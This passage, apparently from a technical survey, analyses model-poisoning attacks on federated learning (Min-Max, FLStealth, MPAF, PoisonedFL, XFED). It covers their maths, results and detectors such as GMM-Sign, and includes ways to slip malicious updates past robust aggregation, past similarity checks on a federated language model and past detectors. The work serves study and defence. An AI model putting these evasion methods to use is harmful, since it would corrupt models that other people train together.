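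Non-IID data increases the spread, which should help the attacker. When Shejwalkar and Houmansadr made the client data for MNIST and Purchase progressively more uneven, the impact of all the attacks they tested rose under both Multi-Krum and the median. The benefit depends on the rule, however. On FEMNIST, whose data is naturally non-IID, Min-Max without access to honest updates had an impact of 74 points against adaptive federated averaging (AFA), which drops updates whose angle to the average is unusual, but only 1 point against Krum. Krum picks the update with the closest neighbours, so it is unlikely to pick a malicious update that a loose limit has allowed to move far from the centre.

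### Results against robust rules

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's main experiments use 20% malicious clients, all of whom take part in every round. The table gives attack impact in percentage points for AlexNet on CIFAR-10, with IID data and 50 clients. None of these attackers sees the honest clients' updates, and only the one in the third column knows the aggregation rule.

| Rule | Accuracy without attack | Attack built for the rule | A Little Is Enough | Min-Max | Min-Sum |
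|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 53.5% | 43.1 | 18.1 | 13.7 | 30.2 |
| Multi-Krum | 67.6% | 35.3 | 19.7 | 31.7 | 30.4 |
| Bulyan | 66.9% | 34.6 | 30.0 | 40.6 | 41.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 67.7% | 45.0 | 19.4 | 38.7 | 27.9 |
| Median | 65.5% | 39.1 | 19.7 | 34.1 | 39.5 |
| AFA | 66.8% | 46.8 | 5.5 | 22.2 | 16.0 |

An attacker who doesn't know the rule does nearly as much damage to Multi-Krum, Bulyan and the median as one who does, provided the attacker picks the better of the two constraints. The gap is larger against Krum and AFA. Small differences in the table mean little because each figure is an average of three runs. Min-Max, for example, did 5 points more damage to Bulyan without access to honest updates than with it, which Shejwalkar and Houmansadr attribute to randomness between runs. Seeing honest updates gave no clear benefit, which makes sense with IID data because ten malicious clients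 already hold a good sample.

Min-Sum does better than Min-Max against Krum, and Min-Max does better against trimmed mean and AFA. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's explanation is that Min-Max searches a much larger region, so its updates do more damage when the server includes them in its average, but Krum rejects them more often. This fits both worked examples, but the constraints don't guarantee that Min-Max's region is larger. If three honest clients send the values 0, 0 and 3, and the attacker pushes downwards, Min-Max allows nothing below 0, while Min-Sum allows values down to −1.

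The attacks are weaker when the server samples clients. When it selected 10 of the 50 clients in each round, the impact of Min-Max fell from 38.7 to 6.5 points against trimmed mean and from 31.7 to 14.5 against Multi-Krum. In many rounds the server selects few malicious clients or none, and honest training repairs some of the damage.

Besides distance, a server can check how the updates vary. Divide-and-conquer, which Shejwalkar and Houmansadr designed in response to their own attacks, uses a random subset of the parameters to find the direction along which the updates vary most, then removes the updates furthest out along it. Malicious clients that all send the same shifted update create this kind of variation. On CIFAR-10, the rule cut the impact of Min-Max to 3.5 points and that of Min-Sum to 2.0, even when the attacker could see the honest updates. It worked less reliably on FEMNIST,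 where honest updates already vary in many directions. Min-Sum had an impact of 79 points on that dataset when the attacker could see the honest updates and 12 when it couldn't.

### Whether the limit leaves room to do damage

The first worked example suggests a problem: when honest clients mostly agree, an update that looks honest may be nearly harmless. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FedReview*, report that this happens in practice. They rewrite the attack with the inverse unit vector as

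g′ = −λ·ḡ, where λ = γ/‖ḡ‖ − 1

so that Min-Max becomes a simple scaling attack whose factor λ changes from round to round. A positive λ reverses the honest mean. The worked examples have λ = −0.67 and λ = 2.46.

The experiments used Purchase and EMNIST, another set of handwritten characters, with 100 clients, 20% of them malicious, and 10 clients per round. Each client trained for five passes over its data before sending an update. Under these conditions, Min-Max had little effect on accuracy even when the server simply averaged the updates. On Purchase, λ varied between −1 and 2, and separate tests showed that the attack did serious damage only when λ exceeded 2.

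Simple arithmetic supports this. If 20% of the updates in a round are −λ·ḡ and the rest average ḡ, the plain mean is

0.8·ḡ − 0.2·λ·ḡ = (0.8 − 0.2·λ)·ḡ

At λ = 2 the global model still moves forward by 40% of the honest step. It stops only at λ = 4 and moves backwards beyond that. Zheng and colleagues' results for fixed values of λ on Purchase follow the same pattern. With plain averaging, accuracy was 85% without an attack and fell to 62% at λ = 3, 18% at λ = 4 and 0.4% at λ = 5.

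The distance limit therefore weakens an attack on averaging and gives the attacker nothing in return. That matters because averaging was the only rule in practical use as of 2021, and Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's main comparison covers only robust rules. The scaling attack also did well when the server filtered updates, which is where the limit is supposed to help. At λ = 5, well outside the range that Min-Max allowed, accuracy fell from 82% to 14% under Multi-Krum, from 85% to 38% under the median and from 85% to 52% under trimmed mean. The median and trimmed mean results aren't surprising, since moving a value further outside the honest range doesn't weaken the attack. The Multi-Krum result is harder to explain, but with only 10 clients per round, some rounds will have contained enough identical malicious updates for them to be selected for their closeness to one another.

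Zheng and colleagues blame the gap between their results and the original ones on the length of local training. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's clients each send a gradient from a single batch. Five passes of local training produce a longer update, in which much of the random variation between batches has probably averaged out. That would make ‖ḡ‖ larger relative to the spread, as in the first worked example. Zheng and colleagues also divided the Purchase data among clients at random, which keeps the spread small.

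Long local training does not always make Min-Max harmless. In *Good Gradients Poison Your Model* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026), clients trained on CIFAR-10 for five passes, and 10% of the 1,000 clients took part in each round. Min-Max raised the error rate to 52% under plain averaging and to 90%, equivalent to random guessing, under Multi-Krum, while several unsuccessful attacks left it near 11%. On MNIST, with two passes, the error under Min-Max never exceeded about 5% with any of the 13 rules tested. Unlike Zheng and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues used unevenly distributed data. Together, the results fit the idea that the spread of honest updates matters more than the number of passes. Zhao and colleagues also varied the number of passes and the unevenness of the data separately, with Multi-Krum as the defence. Min-Max substantially reduced accuracy in the tests with different numbers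 of passes, and Multi-Krum did much worse when the data was very uneven.

### Distance as a penalty

Min-Max and Min-Sum fix the direction and never compute how the malicious update affects the model's loss. Other attacks include the loss in the objective and optimise the direction, with a penalty on distance from honest updates.

FLStealth, from Garg, Jönsson and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning for Autonomous Driving*, is the simplest of these. Each malicious client first trains an honest model θ_H on its own data. It then trains a second model θ_B, starting from the same global model, to minimise

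−κ · loss(θ_B) + MSE(θ_H, θ_B)

where MSE is the mean squared difference between the parameters of the two models. The first term rewards errors and the second keeps θ_B near θ_H, so κ sets the balance. Garg and colleagues use κ = 10⁻⁹. It has to be tiny because the mean squared difference between two models is usually far smaller than the loss. The attack requires no knowledge of the rule and no updates from other clients.

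FLStealth was tested on predicting a car's path from a camera image, with 40 clients, 4 of them malicious, and 10 clients per round. Without an attack, the test loss was between 3.0 and 3.6 under every aggregation rule. FLStealth raised it to 4.7 under Multi-Krum, 5.4 under Krum, 484 under FLTrust, over 3 million under trimmed mean and over 300 billion under plain averaging.

The enormous figures show that penalising distance from an honest model does not limit it. In this task the loss has no upper bound, so a large enough rise in loss can outweigh the penalty for a large distance. FLStealth therefore does not guarantee that an update looks honest, and the rules that compare distances between whole models held up fairly well. The attack had no effect against a defence that tests each client's model on the server's own data and removes those with the highest loss. Staying close to an honest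 model does not help there, because the server directly measures the loss that the attack tries to increase.

### Distance with a Lagrange multiplier

A Lagrange multiplier is a middle course between a fixed penalty and a hard limit: the attacker adjusts the weight on distance until the limit holds. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Agnostic Model Poisoning against Federated Learning*, start from

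maximise F(w′)

subject to d(wᵃ, w′) ≤ d_T

where wᵃ is the malicious client's model, w′ the global model after the attack, F the training loss and d the Euclidean distance. Unlike in Min-Max, the threshold d_T is a number fixed in advance, and the attacker measures distance from the global model instead of from each honest one. With a multiplier β, the problem for a single round becomes

maximise F(w′) − β·(d(wᵃ, w′) − d_T)

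After each round, the attacker should raise β if the distance was above d_T and lower it if there was room to spare:

β ← max(0, β + ε·(d(wᵃ, w′) − d_T))

with step size ε. (Li and colleagues print a minus sign before ε, which would weaken the penalty whenever the attacker broke the limit. The plus sign is what follows from their own Lagrangian.)

Their attacker has no training data but can overhear the models that honest devices send by radio. It builds the malicious model in four steps:

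1. Treat each overheard model as a node in a graph, and use the cosine similarity between each pair as the strength of the link between them.
2. Train a graph autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a graph and reconstructs it, to produce an altered set of similarities that scores well on the objective above.
3. Use the original graph to separate the overheard models into a pattern of similarities and a set of underlying features.
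4. Combine the original features with the altered pattern, and send one of the resulting models.

The last two steps are linear algebra, and the result is a weighted sum of the models in the graph, which helps to explain why it is hard to spot. In a test with five devices, one of them the attacker, the malicious model was closer to the global model than the honest ones were. Accuracy under attack fluctuated around 82% on MNIST, 81% on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and 25% on CIFAR-10. Average accuracy fell by a further 11% to 16% as the number of devices the attacker overheard rose from 3 to 25.

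This is limited evidence about hidden rules. Li and colleagues' server takes a weighted average, and the attacker's objective uses the same average to compute w′, so the attacker effectively knows the rule. They judge stealth by comparing distances and do not run the attack against Krum or another robust rule. The models are support vector machines, which are much simpler than the neural networks in most other experiments. It is also unclear how an attacker with no data would compute the training loss in the objective, since it has no direct way to do so.

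*Graph Representation-based Model Poisoning on Federated Large Language Models* (Cai, Dong and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models. The attacker collects honest updates over several rounds and trains a variational version of the graph autoencoder on them. A Lagrange multiplier again keeps the result close to honest updates, though the paper describes this part only in words. In the test, six clients, two of them malicious, train DistilBERT, a small language model, to sort news articles into four categories. The server removes updates with unusually low cosine similarity, and the malicious ones stayed above its threshold in all 20 rounds.

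Cai and colleagues demonstrate a targeted attack, although they write of substantial damage to accuracy. By the end, the model classified 60% of business articles with financial keywords as sport, while its overall accuracy stayed around 83%. The experiment shows that updates can pass a similarity check and still do harm when a third of the clients are malicious. It provides little evidence about untargeted attacks or other aggregation rules.

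### Updates inside the accepted region

Zhao and colleagues extend the argument with an attack called BAPerturb. They treat every defence as a region around the centre of the honest updates and distinguish three kinds of boundary. A hard boundary, as in Multi-Krum, excludes everything outside it. A semi-soft boundary reduces the weight of suspicious updates according to some feature such as similarity, and a soft boundary reduces it smoothly. They claim that even "good gradients", updates the server would accept, can together produce a bad model if the attacker chooses them carefully.

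For a hard boundary, the attacker looks for starting updates wᵢ that solve

minimise Σᵢ [1 − cos(wᵢ, c) + γ·‖wᵢ − c‖]

subject to cos(wᵢ, c) ≥ cos(θ_min) and ‖wᵢ − c‖ ≥ M

Here γ is a fixed weight and c is the centre, for which the attacker uses the update the server sent out in the previous round. The second constraint reverses the one in Min-Max, which pushes the update outwards up to a maximum distance. BAPerturb instead pulls the update towards the centre but keeps it at least a distance M away, so that it points in roughly the right direction and is just far enough from the centre to have an effect. For the other two kinds of boundary, the attacker picks an update whose similarity or weight is close to a chosen value. In every case, the attacker then flips the signs of some entries, at a rate that varies from round to round.

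In the cross-device experiments above, BAPerturb was often much stronger than earlier attacks. On MNIST, it raised the error rate to 69% under trimmed mean and 72% under Bulyan, while Min-Max and Min-Sum left it below 5%. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the model to random guessing under seven of the 13 rules, including plain averaging. But FLAME and RoseAgg, a rule designed against colluding clients, kept the error below 2% on MNIST and at 20% or less on CIFAR-10. Min-Max was also stronger than BAPerturb against Multi-Krum on CIFAR-10, with an error of 90% compared with 46%.

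The results are more convincing than the explanation. Flipping signs can move an update far from its starting point, and the formula includes no check that the result is still inside the region. The damage under plain averaging isn't evidence about boundaries either, since averaging accepts every update. It would help to know how often each rule accepted the malicious updates.

### What each attack has to know

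None of these attacks requires the exact aggregation rule, though the graph autoencoder is a partial exception. The assumptions they rely on instead differ considerably between attacks.

| Attack | Form of the limit | Assumption about the rule | Honest updates needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Little Is Enough | set number of standard deviations per parameter | accepts values near the honest mean | those of the malicious clients, if data is IID |
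| Min-Max and Min-Sum | hard limit taken from honest updates | accepts updates within the honest spread; known rules guide the choice of direction | everyone's, or those of the malicious clients as a sample |
| FLStealth | penalty with a fixed weight | none | each malicious client's own |
| Graph autoencoder | Lagrange multiplier with a preset threshold | weighted average with a distance check | other clients' models, overheard |
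| Version for language models | Lagrange multiplier | checks distance or similarity | other clients' updates, collected over several rounds |
| BAPerturb | region around the last global update | type of boundary | candidates from the clients in the round |

The graph attacks need no training data, but they do need other clients' updates, which are usually harder to get. Li and colleagues argue that radio signals are easy to intercept and that encryption only partly prevents this. Zheng and colleagues argue that an attacker could read the updates if they are sent unencrypted or under a key that all clients share, but probably not if each client has its own key.

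Min-Max and Min-Sum can run on updates that the malicious clients compute honestly, but those clients need real data and a way to pool their results. A client working alone has no second update to compare with its own, so XFED estimates the distance limit without seeing any other client's update.

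## Pushing the model in one fixed direction throughout training

A distance limit applies to one round at a time. If the malicious updates in two rounds point in different directions, the second can undo some of the damage done by the first. An attacker who pushes in the same direction every round therefore needs to achieve less in each one. The attacker can also choose the direction arbitrarily, which requires no honest updates and makes it possible to use fake clients that have no data.

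### Pulling the model towards a random one

Cao and Gong (2022), in *MPAF*, introduced an attack for such clients. The attacker picks a base model b with the same architecture as the global model and low accuracy, for example one with random parameters. The aim is to

minimise ‖w(T) − b‖

where w(T) is the global model after the last round, T. In each round, every fake client sends

g′ = λ·(b − w(t−1))

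which points from the current global model to the base model. The attacker needs nothing except the global model that the server sends out. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024), which compares attackers by cost and impact, places MPAF at the cheap end of the range, although *XFED* points out that fake clients may fail a server's client verification.

Cao and Gong set the scaling factor λ to a million. Their main experiments have 1,000 genuine clients and 100 fake ones, and on two of the three datasets the server multiplies the aggregate by a learning rate of 0.01. With plain averaging, the fake clients therefore move the global model by

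0.01 × (100/1,100) × 1,000,000 ≈ 909

times its distance from b. The model flies past the base model and lands about 908 times as far away on the other side, and the next round throws it back further still. (To land on b, ignoring the honest updates, λ would have to be 1,100.) So under plain averaging, the attack works through sheer size and doesn't achieve its stated objective. Random noise scaled up by the same factor did just as well, and 1% of fake clients was enough for either attack to reduce the model to random guessing.

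Robust rules prevent this. Under trimmed mean, fake values outside the honest range shift the aggregate slightly towards b, but moving them further out has no additional effect. Cao and Gong found that the damage levelled off once λ reached about 1. On Purchase with trimmed mean, MPAF reduced accuracy by 32 points with 10% fake clients and by 49 points with 25%. Two simpler attacks, one sending random noise and the other reversing the last global change, reduced it by at most 4 points with 10% fake clients. Cao and Gong suspected that the simpler attacks pushed the model in different directions in different rounds, so their effects cancelled out.

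Norm clipping helped only partly. When the server clipped updates before applying trimmed mean, it reached at most 68% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST under attack, compared with 85% with no attack and no clipping. A tighter threshold shortened the fake updates further, but it also shortened the honest ones and lowered accuracy even without an attack.

### Cancellation between rounds

Cao and Gong presented MPAF as consistent from round to round because its target never changes. Xie, Fang and Gong tested this in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024, published at CVPR 2025) by measuring the flipping rate, the share of coordinates in a malicious update whose sign differs from the previous round. On MNIST with trimmed mean, MPAF's flipping rate was above 35% in every round. The Fang attack flipped about 10% of signs during roughly the first 1,000 rounds,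 when it also kept the error high. In the last 1,500 or so rounds, it flipped more than 40%, and the global model recovered.

A simple calculation illustrates how much sign flips reduce the distance an attack moves a parameter. Suppose the attack moves a parameter by one unit per round for 6,000 rounds. If the sign never changes, the parameter ends up 6,000 units away. If the sign flips at random with 35% probability each round, the typical distance is only about 106 units. Even with a 10% probability, it is about 230 units.

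The measurements don't fully separate cause from effect. The Fang attack reverses the direction of honest training, and honest updates are mostly noise when a model has nearly converged, so a high flipping rate at that point may be a result of the attack's failure as well as a cause. MPAF's rate is harder to understand. With a fixed base model, a sign can flip only when a parameter crosses its target value. Parameters that have reached their targets could well hover around them and cross often, but Xie and colleagues don't explain why more than a third of all parameters would do so in every round from the start.

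*Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) gives a theoretical basis for the idea that small, persistent pushes add up. It considers training methods whose result does not change when the clients' identities are reshuffled separately in each round. Any method without memory has this property, including Krum, the median and trimmed mean. The paper proves that for every such method there is a well-behaved (strongly convex) problem on which some error always remains. An attacker can hide a small bias within the normal variation of honest updates, and a server that judges each round separately cannot tell it from noise, even if it always comes from the same clients.

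### Deriving PoisonedFL

Xie and colleagues' own attack, PoisonedFL, relies on the observation that an accurate model becomes nearly useless if its parameters move far enough in a random direction. The attacker can therefore use how far the parameters have moved in that direction as a proxy for the loss, without computing the loss itself.

The final global model is the initial one plus the sum of all the aggregated updates:

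w(T) = w(0) + g(1) + … + g(T), where g(t) is the output of the aggregation rule in round t

Before the attack, the attacker draws a random sign vector s, with +1 or −1 for each parameter at equal odds. (In the Fang attack, s stood for the direction of honest training. Here it has nothing to do with training.) The attacker would like to solve the all-rounds problem:

maximise ‖g(1) + … + g(T)‖

subject to sign(g(1) + … + g(T)) = s

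by choosing every malicious update in every round. This is impossible in practice because the attacker has to send this round's updates before the later honest updates exist. Those later updates will depend on global models that the current attack helps to shape.

Xie and colleagues replace it with a problem for each round:

maximise ‖g(t)‖ subject to sign(g(t)) = s

If every round meets this constraint, the total does too. The per-round constraint is stricter than the old one, which allowed a parameter to move the wrong way in some rounds as long as its total had the right sign. The stricter constraint may therefore exclude the best attack, but it doesn't depend on future rounds.

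The attacker still can't solve it, because g(t) is the output of a hidden rule applied to unseen honest updates. The last step is to impose the signs on the malicious updates instead of on the aggregate. Every fake client sends

g′ = k(t) ⊙ s

where k(t) is a vector of non-negative magnitudes and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The hope is that if enough clients send updates with signs s, the aggregate will mostly have those signs as well. Nothing guarantees this, but on Purchase it worked. The signs of the aggregate matched s in 94.9% of parameters under FLAME and in at least 99.8% under Multi-Krum, the median, trimmed mean, norm bounding and FLTrust.

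Only the signs of the update are fixed, and its direction can vary a lot with k(t). But two updates with the same signs are never more than 90° apart, so they can't cancel each other.

### Choosing the magnitudes

Large magnitudes do more damage if the server accepts them, but they also make the updates easier to filter out. PoisonedFL splits the magnitude vector into a scaling factor and a vector of length 1:

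k(t) = λ(t)·v(t)

The vector v(t) sets the relative sizes of the entries, and the attacker wants these to resemble an honest update. The attacker knows the last global change, g(t−1) = w(t−1) − w(t−2), and the last malicious update. It rescales the malicious update to the length of the global change, subtracts it, and treats the remainder as the honest contribution:

r = g(t−1) − ‖g(t−1)‖ · (k(t−1) ⊙ s) / ‖k(t−1)‖

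v(t) = |r| / ‖r‖

Here |r| takes the absolute value of each entry, since s already supplies the signs.

Take a model with two parameters and s = (+1, −1). Suppose the last malicious update had the direction (0.6, −0.8) and the global model moved by (4, 3), a distance of 5. The attacker subtracts 5 × (0.6, −0.8) = (3, −4) and gets r = (1, 7), which suggests that the honest clients are mainly increasing the second parameter. Scaled to length 1, the magnitudes of r are about (0.14, 0.99). Applying the signs in s gives the next malicious update a direction of about (0.14, −0.99), which mainly decreases the second parameter.

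The estimate is crude because it treats the malicious contribution as having the same magnitude as the whole global change, regardless of how the aggregation rule handled it. If the server had adopted the malicious update outright, r would be zero and v(t) would be undefined.

The scaling factor follows the last global change too:

λ(t) = c(t)·‖w(t−1) − w(t−2)‖

The attacker scales each malicious update to the last global change, reasoning that a large update will look normal after a large change. Xie and colleagues start with c = 8, which makes each malicious update eight times as long as the last global change. In their default setting, about 24 of the 144 clients in a round are fake. With plain averaging, the fake clients alone move the model by 8 × 24/144 ≈ 1.33 times the previous change. The steps grow by about a third each round, and the model soon becomes useless. Robust rules interrupt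 this growth by rejecting or shortening the updates, so the attacker needs a way to tell when c is too high.

### The sign-matching test

The attacker counts the global model parameters whose change over a recent window (50 rounds in the experiments) has the same sign as s. If the server has been filtering out the malicious updates, s has had no influence and about half of the signs should match. If the count is significantly higher than that at the 1% level, the attacker concludes that the attack is getting through and leaves c unchanged. Otherwise, the attacker multiplies c by 0.7, but never lets c fall below 0.5.

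For a model with d parameters, the number of matches under pure chance follows a binomial distribution with mean d/2 and standard deviation √d/2. The 1% threshold is about 2.33 standard deviations above the mean.

| Parameters | Expected matches | Standard deviation | Matches needed | Share of all parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 50 | about 5,117 | 51.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 500 | about 501,163 | 50.1% |

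A binomial distribution normally requires independent trials, and the parameters of a neural network don't change independently. The test is valid anyway because the randomness comes from s. Take any change in the model, however correlated its entries are, and hold it fixed. If s had no influence on that change, each entry of s is still a fair coin toss that matches with probability ½, independently of the others. The number of matches is therefore binomial for every possible change. Suppose, as an extreme case, that all the parameters rise together. The number of matches is then the number of +1s in s, which is binomial. With a non-random s, such as +1 everywhere, the same movement would match in every parameter and the test would be worthless. (A parameter that doesn't change at all matches neither sign, which only makes the test more cautious.)

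The argument assumes that s has never influenced the model. If earlier malicious updates got through and the server then began to block them, honest training would tend to undo the damage by moving parameters against s. Matches would fall below half, and the test would correctly report failure.

Repeated testing is a bigger complication because, as Xie and colleagues describe it, the attacker runs the test in every round. If the server blocked the attack throughout, 1% of the tests would still falsely indicate success on average, or about 60 in 6,000 rounds. These false successes would come in clusters, because s never changes and consecutive windows share almost all of their rounds. So the 1% level is not the chance of a false success over the whole attack.

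A false success does the attacker little harm, since it only delays a reduction in c. Failures matter more because c never goes back up. Seven failed tests in a row reduce it from 8 to 0.66, close to the minimum, and seven consecutive tests use nearly the same 50 rounds. So c could fall close to the minimum before the window contains much evidence about any of the values in between.

The test is also easy to pass. With a million parameters, a lead of about a tenth of a percentage point counts as success, so a positive result shows only that the attack had some effect on the model. Other attacks use the returned model more directly, to judge how much damage an update did.

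### Results

Xie and colleagues tested PoisonedFL on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, Purchase, CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST. They used 1,200 genuine clients and 240 fake ones (20% of the genuine number, or a sixth of the total). The server sampled 10% of all clients per round, for 6,000 to 10,000 rounds. The tests covered plain averaging and eight defences: Multi-Krum, the median, trimmed mean, norm bounding, FLTrust, FLAME, FLDetector and FLCert. FLCert divides the clients into groups (ten here), trains a separate model for each group and takes a majority vote among the models.

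PoisonedFL raised the error rate by between 15.84 and 90.67 percentage points. In 29 of the 45 combinations of dataset and defence (counting plain averaging as a defence), the model did about as well as random guessing or worse. The attack was much weaker in later measurements. The table gives error rates in per cent for two of the datasets.

| Defence | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, MPAF | CIFAR-10, PoisonedFL | Purchase, no attack | Purchase, MPAF | Purchase, PoisonedFL |
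|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 34.2 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 8.7 | 99.2 | 99.3 |
| Multi-Krum | 34.8 | 34.8 | 90.0 | 11.1 | 12.1 | 73.6 |
| Median | 34.5 | 61.0 | 90.0 | 16.7 | 37.3 | 70.5 |
| Trimmed mean | 34.7 | 67.7 | 90.0 | 8.4 | 35.1 | 53.9 |
| Norm bounding | 35.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 8.3 | 26.0 | 70.7 |
| FLTrust | 34.8 | 34.0 | 88.8 | 21.5 | 23.5 | 67.3 |
| FLAME | 37.5 | 37.0 | 80.1 | 12.3 | 12.0 | 28.1 |
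| FLCert | 37.9 | 61.6 | 90.0 | 18.3 | 34.9 | 43.6 |
| FLDetector | 34.5 | 34.5 | 90.0 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 99.4 |

MPAF works well against rules that limit or trim extreme values but has no effect on those that reject whole updates, as expected with a scaling factor of a million. PoisonedFL works against both kinds. It also caused a higher error rate than all seven competing attacks in 32 of the 40 cases with a defence, even though five of those attacks had access to every honest update and two of the five also had access to the aggregation rule. One clear exception was trimmed mean on Purchase, where the Fang attack reached an error rate of 70%.

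On Purchase, about 32% of the malicious updates got past Multi-Krum and 44% got past FLAME. Under FLTrust, each fake client received slightly more trust on average than each honest one (0.008 of the total, compared with 0.007). This is surprising because a random direction should be almost perpendicular to the server's reference update and so receive hardly any trust. The fake clients' scores varied widely between rounds, so they may have received high trust in some rounds and none in others.

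FLDetector seems to have made PoisonedFL more damaging. The attack's updates are unusually consistent from round to round, so the detector classified every fake client as honest. In this experiment, the server removed any clients that FLDetector flagged and then retrained with the median. The error was 99.4%, compared with 70.5% for the median alone. The two should have been close if the server had removed nobody, so FLDetector probably removed honest clients, which left the fake ones as a larger share of those remaining.

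### Which parts of the attack matter

Xie and colleagues changed one component of the attack at a time on CIFAR-10. Giving every parameter the same magnitude, instead of using the estimate v(t), made the attack much weaker against Multi-Krum and FLTrust but made little difference against the other defences. A fixed scaling factor of 100,000 worked about as well as an adjusted one against the median, trimmed mean and norm bounding, but much worse against Multi-Krum and FLDetector. The adjustments therefore matter mostly against defences that assess an update as a whole. The choice of s hardly mattered, with errors of 88% to 90% under FLTrust and 81% to 87% under FLAME across six random vectors.

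With fake clients equal to only 5% of the genuine ones, the attack still broke every defence on CIFAR-10 except Multi-Krum and FLAME. It was equally effective on IID and strongly non-IID data, whereas the competing attacks were less effective when the data was close to IID. That makes sense for Min-Max and Min-Sum, which base their limits on the spread of honest updates. On Fashion-MNIST, the share of clients sampled per round barely affected any of the attacks. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr had found that sampling weakened Min-Max considerably, but here Min-Max did little damage to most defences in the first place.

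None of these tests isolates consistency between rounds, which is supposed to be the main reason for the attack's success. The direct test would draw a new s in every round and leave everything else unchanged. Some evidence suggests that consistency alone isn't enough. A Little Is Enough also perturbs every parameter with a constant sign, yet in the same CIFAR-10 experiments it never raised the error by more than about 3 points, even with access to all the honest updates.

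The push probably also has to be large. Honest clients start each round from the damaged model and train it back towards lower loss, so a persistent push has to be stronger than that correction. Xie and colleagues report how far the global model moved from its starting point on Purchase under six aggregation rules. PoisonedFL moved it between 66 (under FLAME) and 709 (under the median), while none of the other attacks moved it further than 114 under any of the six. The error was also lowest under FLAME, where PoisonedFL moved the model least.

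### Defences built for this attack

Constant signs can reveal which clients are fake. Xie and colleagues designed a detector, GMM-Sign, that counts how many signs in each client's update flip from one round to the next and averages the count over recent rounds. The count is zero for PoisonedFL's fake clients. The server fits a mixture of two bell curves to the averaged counts, removes the clients in the group with fewer flips and retrains without them. If the two groups are too close together, it removes nobody.

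This detector catches the original attack, but the attacker can easily evade it. Each fake client flips a random share α of its signs and shrinks the flipped entries to near zero (10⁻⁶ in the experiments). The flipped entries add to the count but are too small to push the model back. On CIFAR-10, with the median, trimmed mean or norm bounding as the aggregation rule, the detector no longer found any fake clients once α exceeded about 8%, and the attack still reduced the model to random guessing.

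If each fake client chooses its flips independently in every round, α = 8% changes about 15% of the signs between consecutive rounds. This was enough to evade the detector, which suggests that honest clients' signs didn't flip very often either. The evasion also relies on the detector counting a sign flip in an entry of size 10⁻⁶ like any other flip. A server could ignore entries that small, but Xie and colleagues did not test that.

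A second detector, GMM-Magnitude, relies on all fake clients sending the same update in a given round. It measures how far each client's update is from its nearest neighbours over 20 rounds and removes the group with the smaller distances. The attacker responds by adding different random noise to each fake client's magnitudes. Detection fails only once the noise is about 1.2 times as long as the magnitude vector. The attack still works with this much noise because the noise is independent across clients and largely averages out. With 24 fake clients in a round, the noise in their mean is only about a quarter as long as the shared part, and the attack brought the error to around 90%.

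The server can also leave the clients' updates unchanged and rescale the total change w(T) − w(0) to a preset length at the end of training. On Purchase with the median, this lowered the error, but the error remained high. Rescaling shortens the distance the model has moved but keeps the direction the attacker chose.

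## Estimating honest updates from past global models

The server doesn't show one client's update to another, but the change in the global model each round,

Δ(t) = w(t) − w(t−1)

is the aggregation rule's output. Under plain averaging, it is exactly the mean of all the updates. An attacker who stores the global models therefore has a record of how the clients have been moving the model, without intercepting anything. PoisonedFL already uses the latest of these changes to set its magnitudes, as Xie and colleagues describe.

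The record of past global models mixes malicious contributions with honest ones. It also contains only one vector per round, which gives some information about the average client update but little about how much the updates differ.

*Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* is an early example of this idea, in which a single malicious client tries to make the model misclassify one chosen example. The client takes the last change in the global model, subtracts its own contribution and assumes that the other clients will contribute the remainder again. If the server left the client out for several rounds, the client divides the total change by the number of rounds. It then optimises its update starting from the global model that this estimate predicts. In round 2, using the estimate raised the global model's confidence in the wrong label from 0.63 to 0.82, and from 0.17 to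 0.47 for a stealthier version of the attack. By round 4, the basic attack had reached almost full confidence even without the estimate.

### Malicious clients that work alone

Zhang and colleagues note in *SoK* that many attacks require eavesdropping on honest updates or collusion between malicious clients. In *XFED*, Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan present an attack that requires neither. Each malicious client has its own training data and code, and the sequence of global models. It doesn't know the aggregation rule and exchanges nothing with other malicious clients.

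The practical argument for this restriction is that controlling 20% of a million clients takes 200,000 devices, and keeping that many in contact is expensive and gives defenders something to detect. XFED removes the need for contact, but the attacker still has to compromise the devices.

Mouri and colleagues call an attack non-collusive if the malicious clients share no private information that they obtain during training, though they may share what they had beforehand, such as the attack's code. Some earlier rule-agnostic attacks seem to meet this definition, although the paper presents its own attack, XFED, as the first to do so. In FLStealth, each malicious client works from its own data, and MPAF's fake clients need only a base model that the attacker can choose in advance. XFED's novelty is that a client with only one honest update can estimate a distance limit.

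Malicious clients can act together without communicating. If they all receive every global model, they have the same history and calculate the same scaling factor. If their data is IID, their honest updates are also similar, so the malicious updates they derive from those are similar too.

### From an outlier test to a scaling factor

XFED uses the same form as Min-Max, except that each malicious client i starts from its own honest update instead of a mean:

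g′ᵢ = gᵢ + γ·p

The perturbation direction p is the inverse unit vector or the inverse sign, scaled to length 1. A client working alone can't use the inverse standard deviation because it has only one update. Since p has length 1, γ is the distance between the malicious update and the honest one. Ideally, the client would

maximise γ = ‖g′ᵢ − gᵢ‖

subject to γ not being an outlier among the distances ‖gⱼ − gₖ‖ between honest updates

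This limit is looser than Min-Max's limit, which restricts the distance from every honest update. In XFED, a client whose honest update is already unusual can move a further γ away from the others.

The client can't observe the distances between honest updates, so it estimates γ from past global changes:

1. Store the last few global changes, Δ(t). The default is eight.
2. For each parameter, compute the median of the stored changes and their median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance from that median.
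3. For each parameter, compute s = median + λ·MAD, where λ is a fixed multiplier.
4. Set γ to the length of the vector s.

Suppose one parameter changed by 0.10, 0.12, 0.08, 0.11 and 0.40 in the last five rounds. The median is 0.11. The distances from it are 0.01, 0.01, 0.03, 0 and 0.29, so the MAD is 0.01. With λ = 4, s is 0.11 + 4 × 0.01 = 0.15, whereas using the mean and standard deviation would give 0.64. The outlier's size doesn't affect s, which would still be 0.15 if the last change had been 40.

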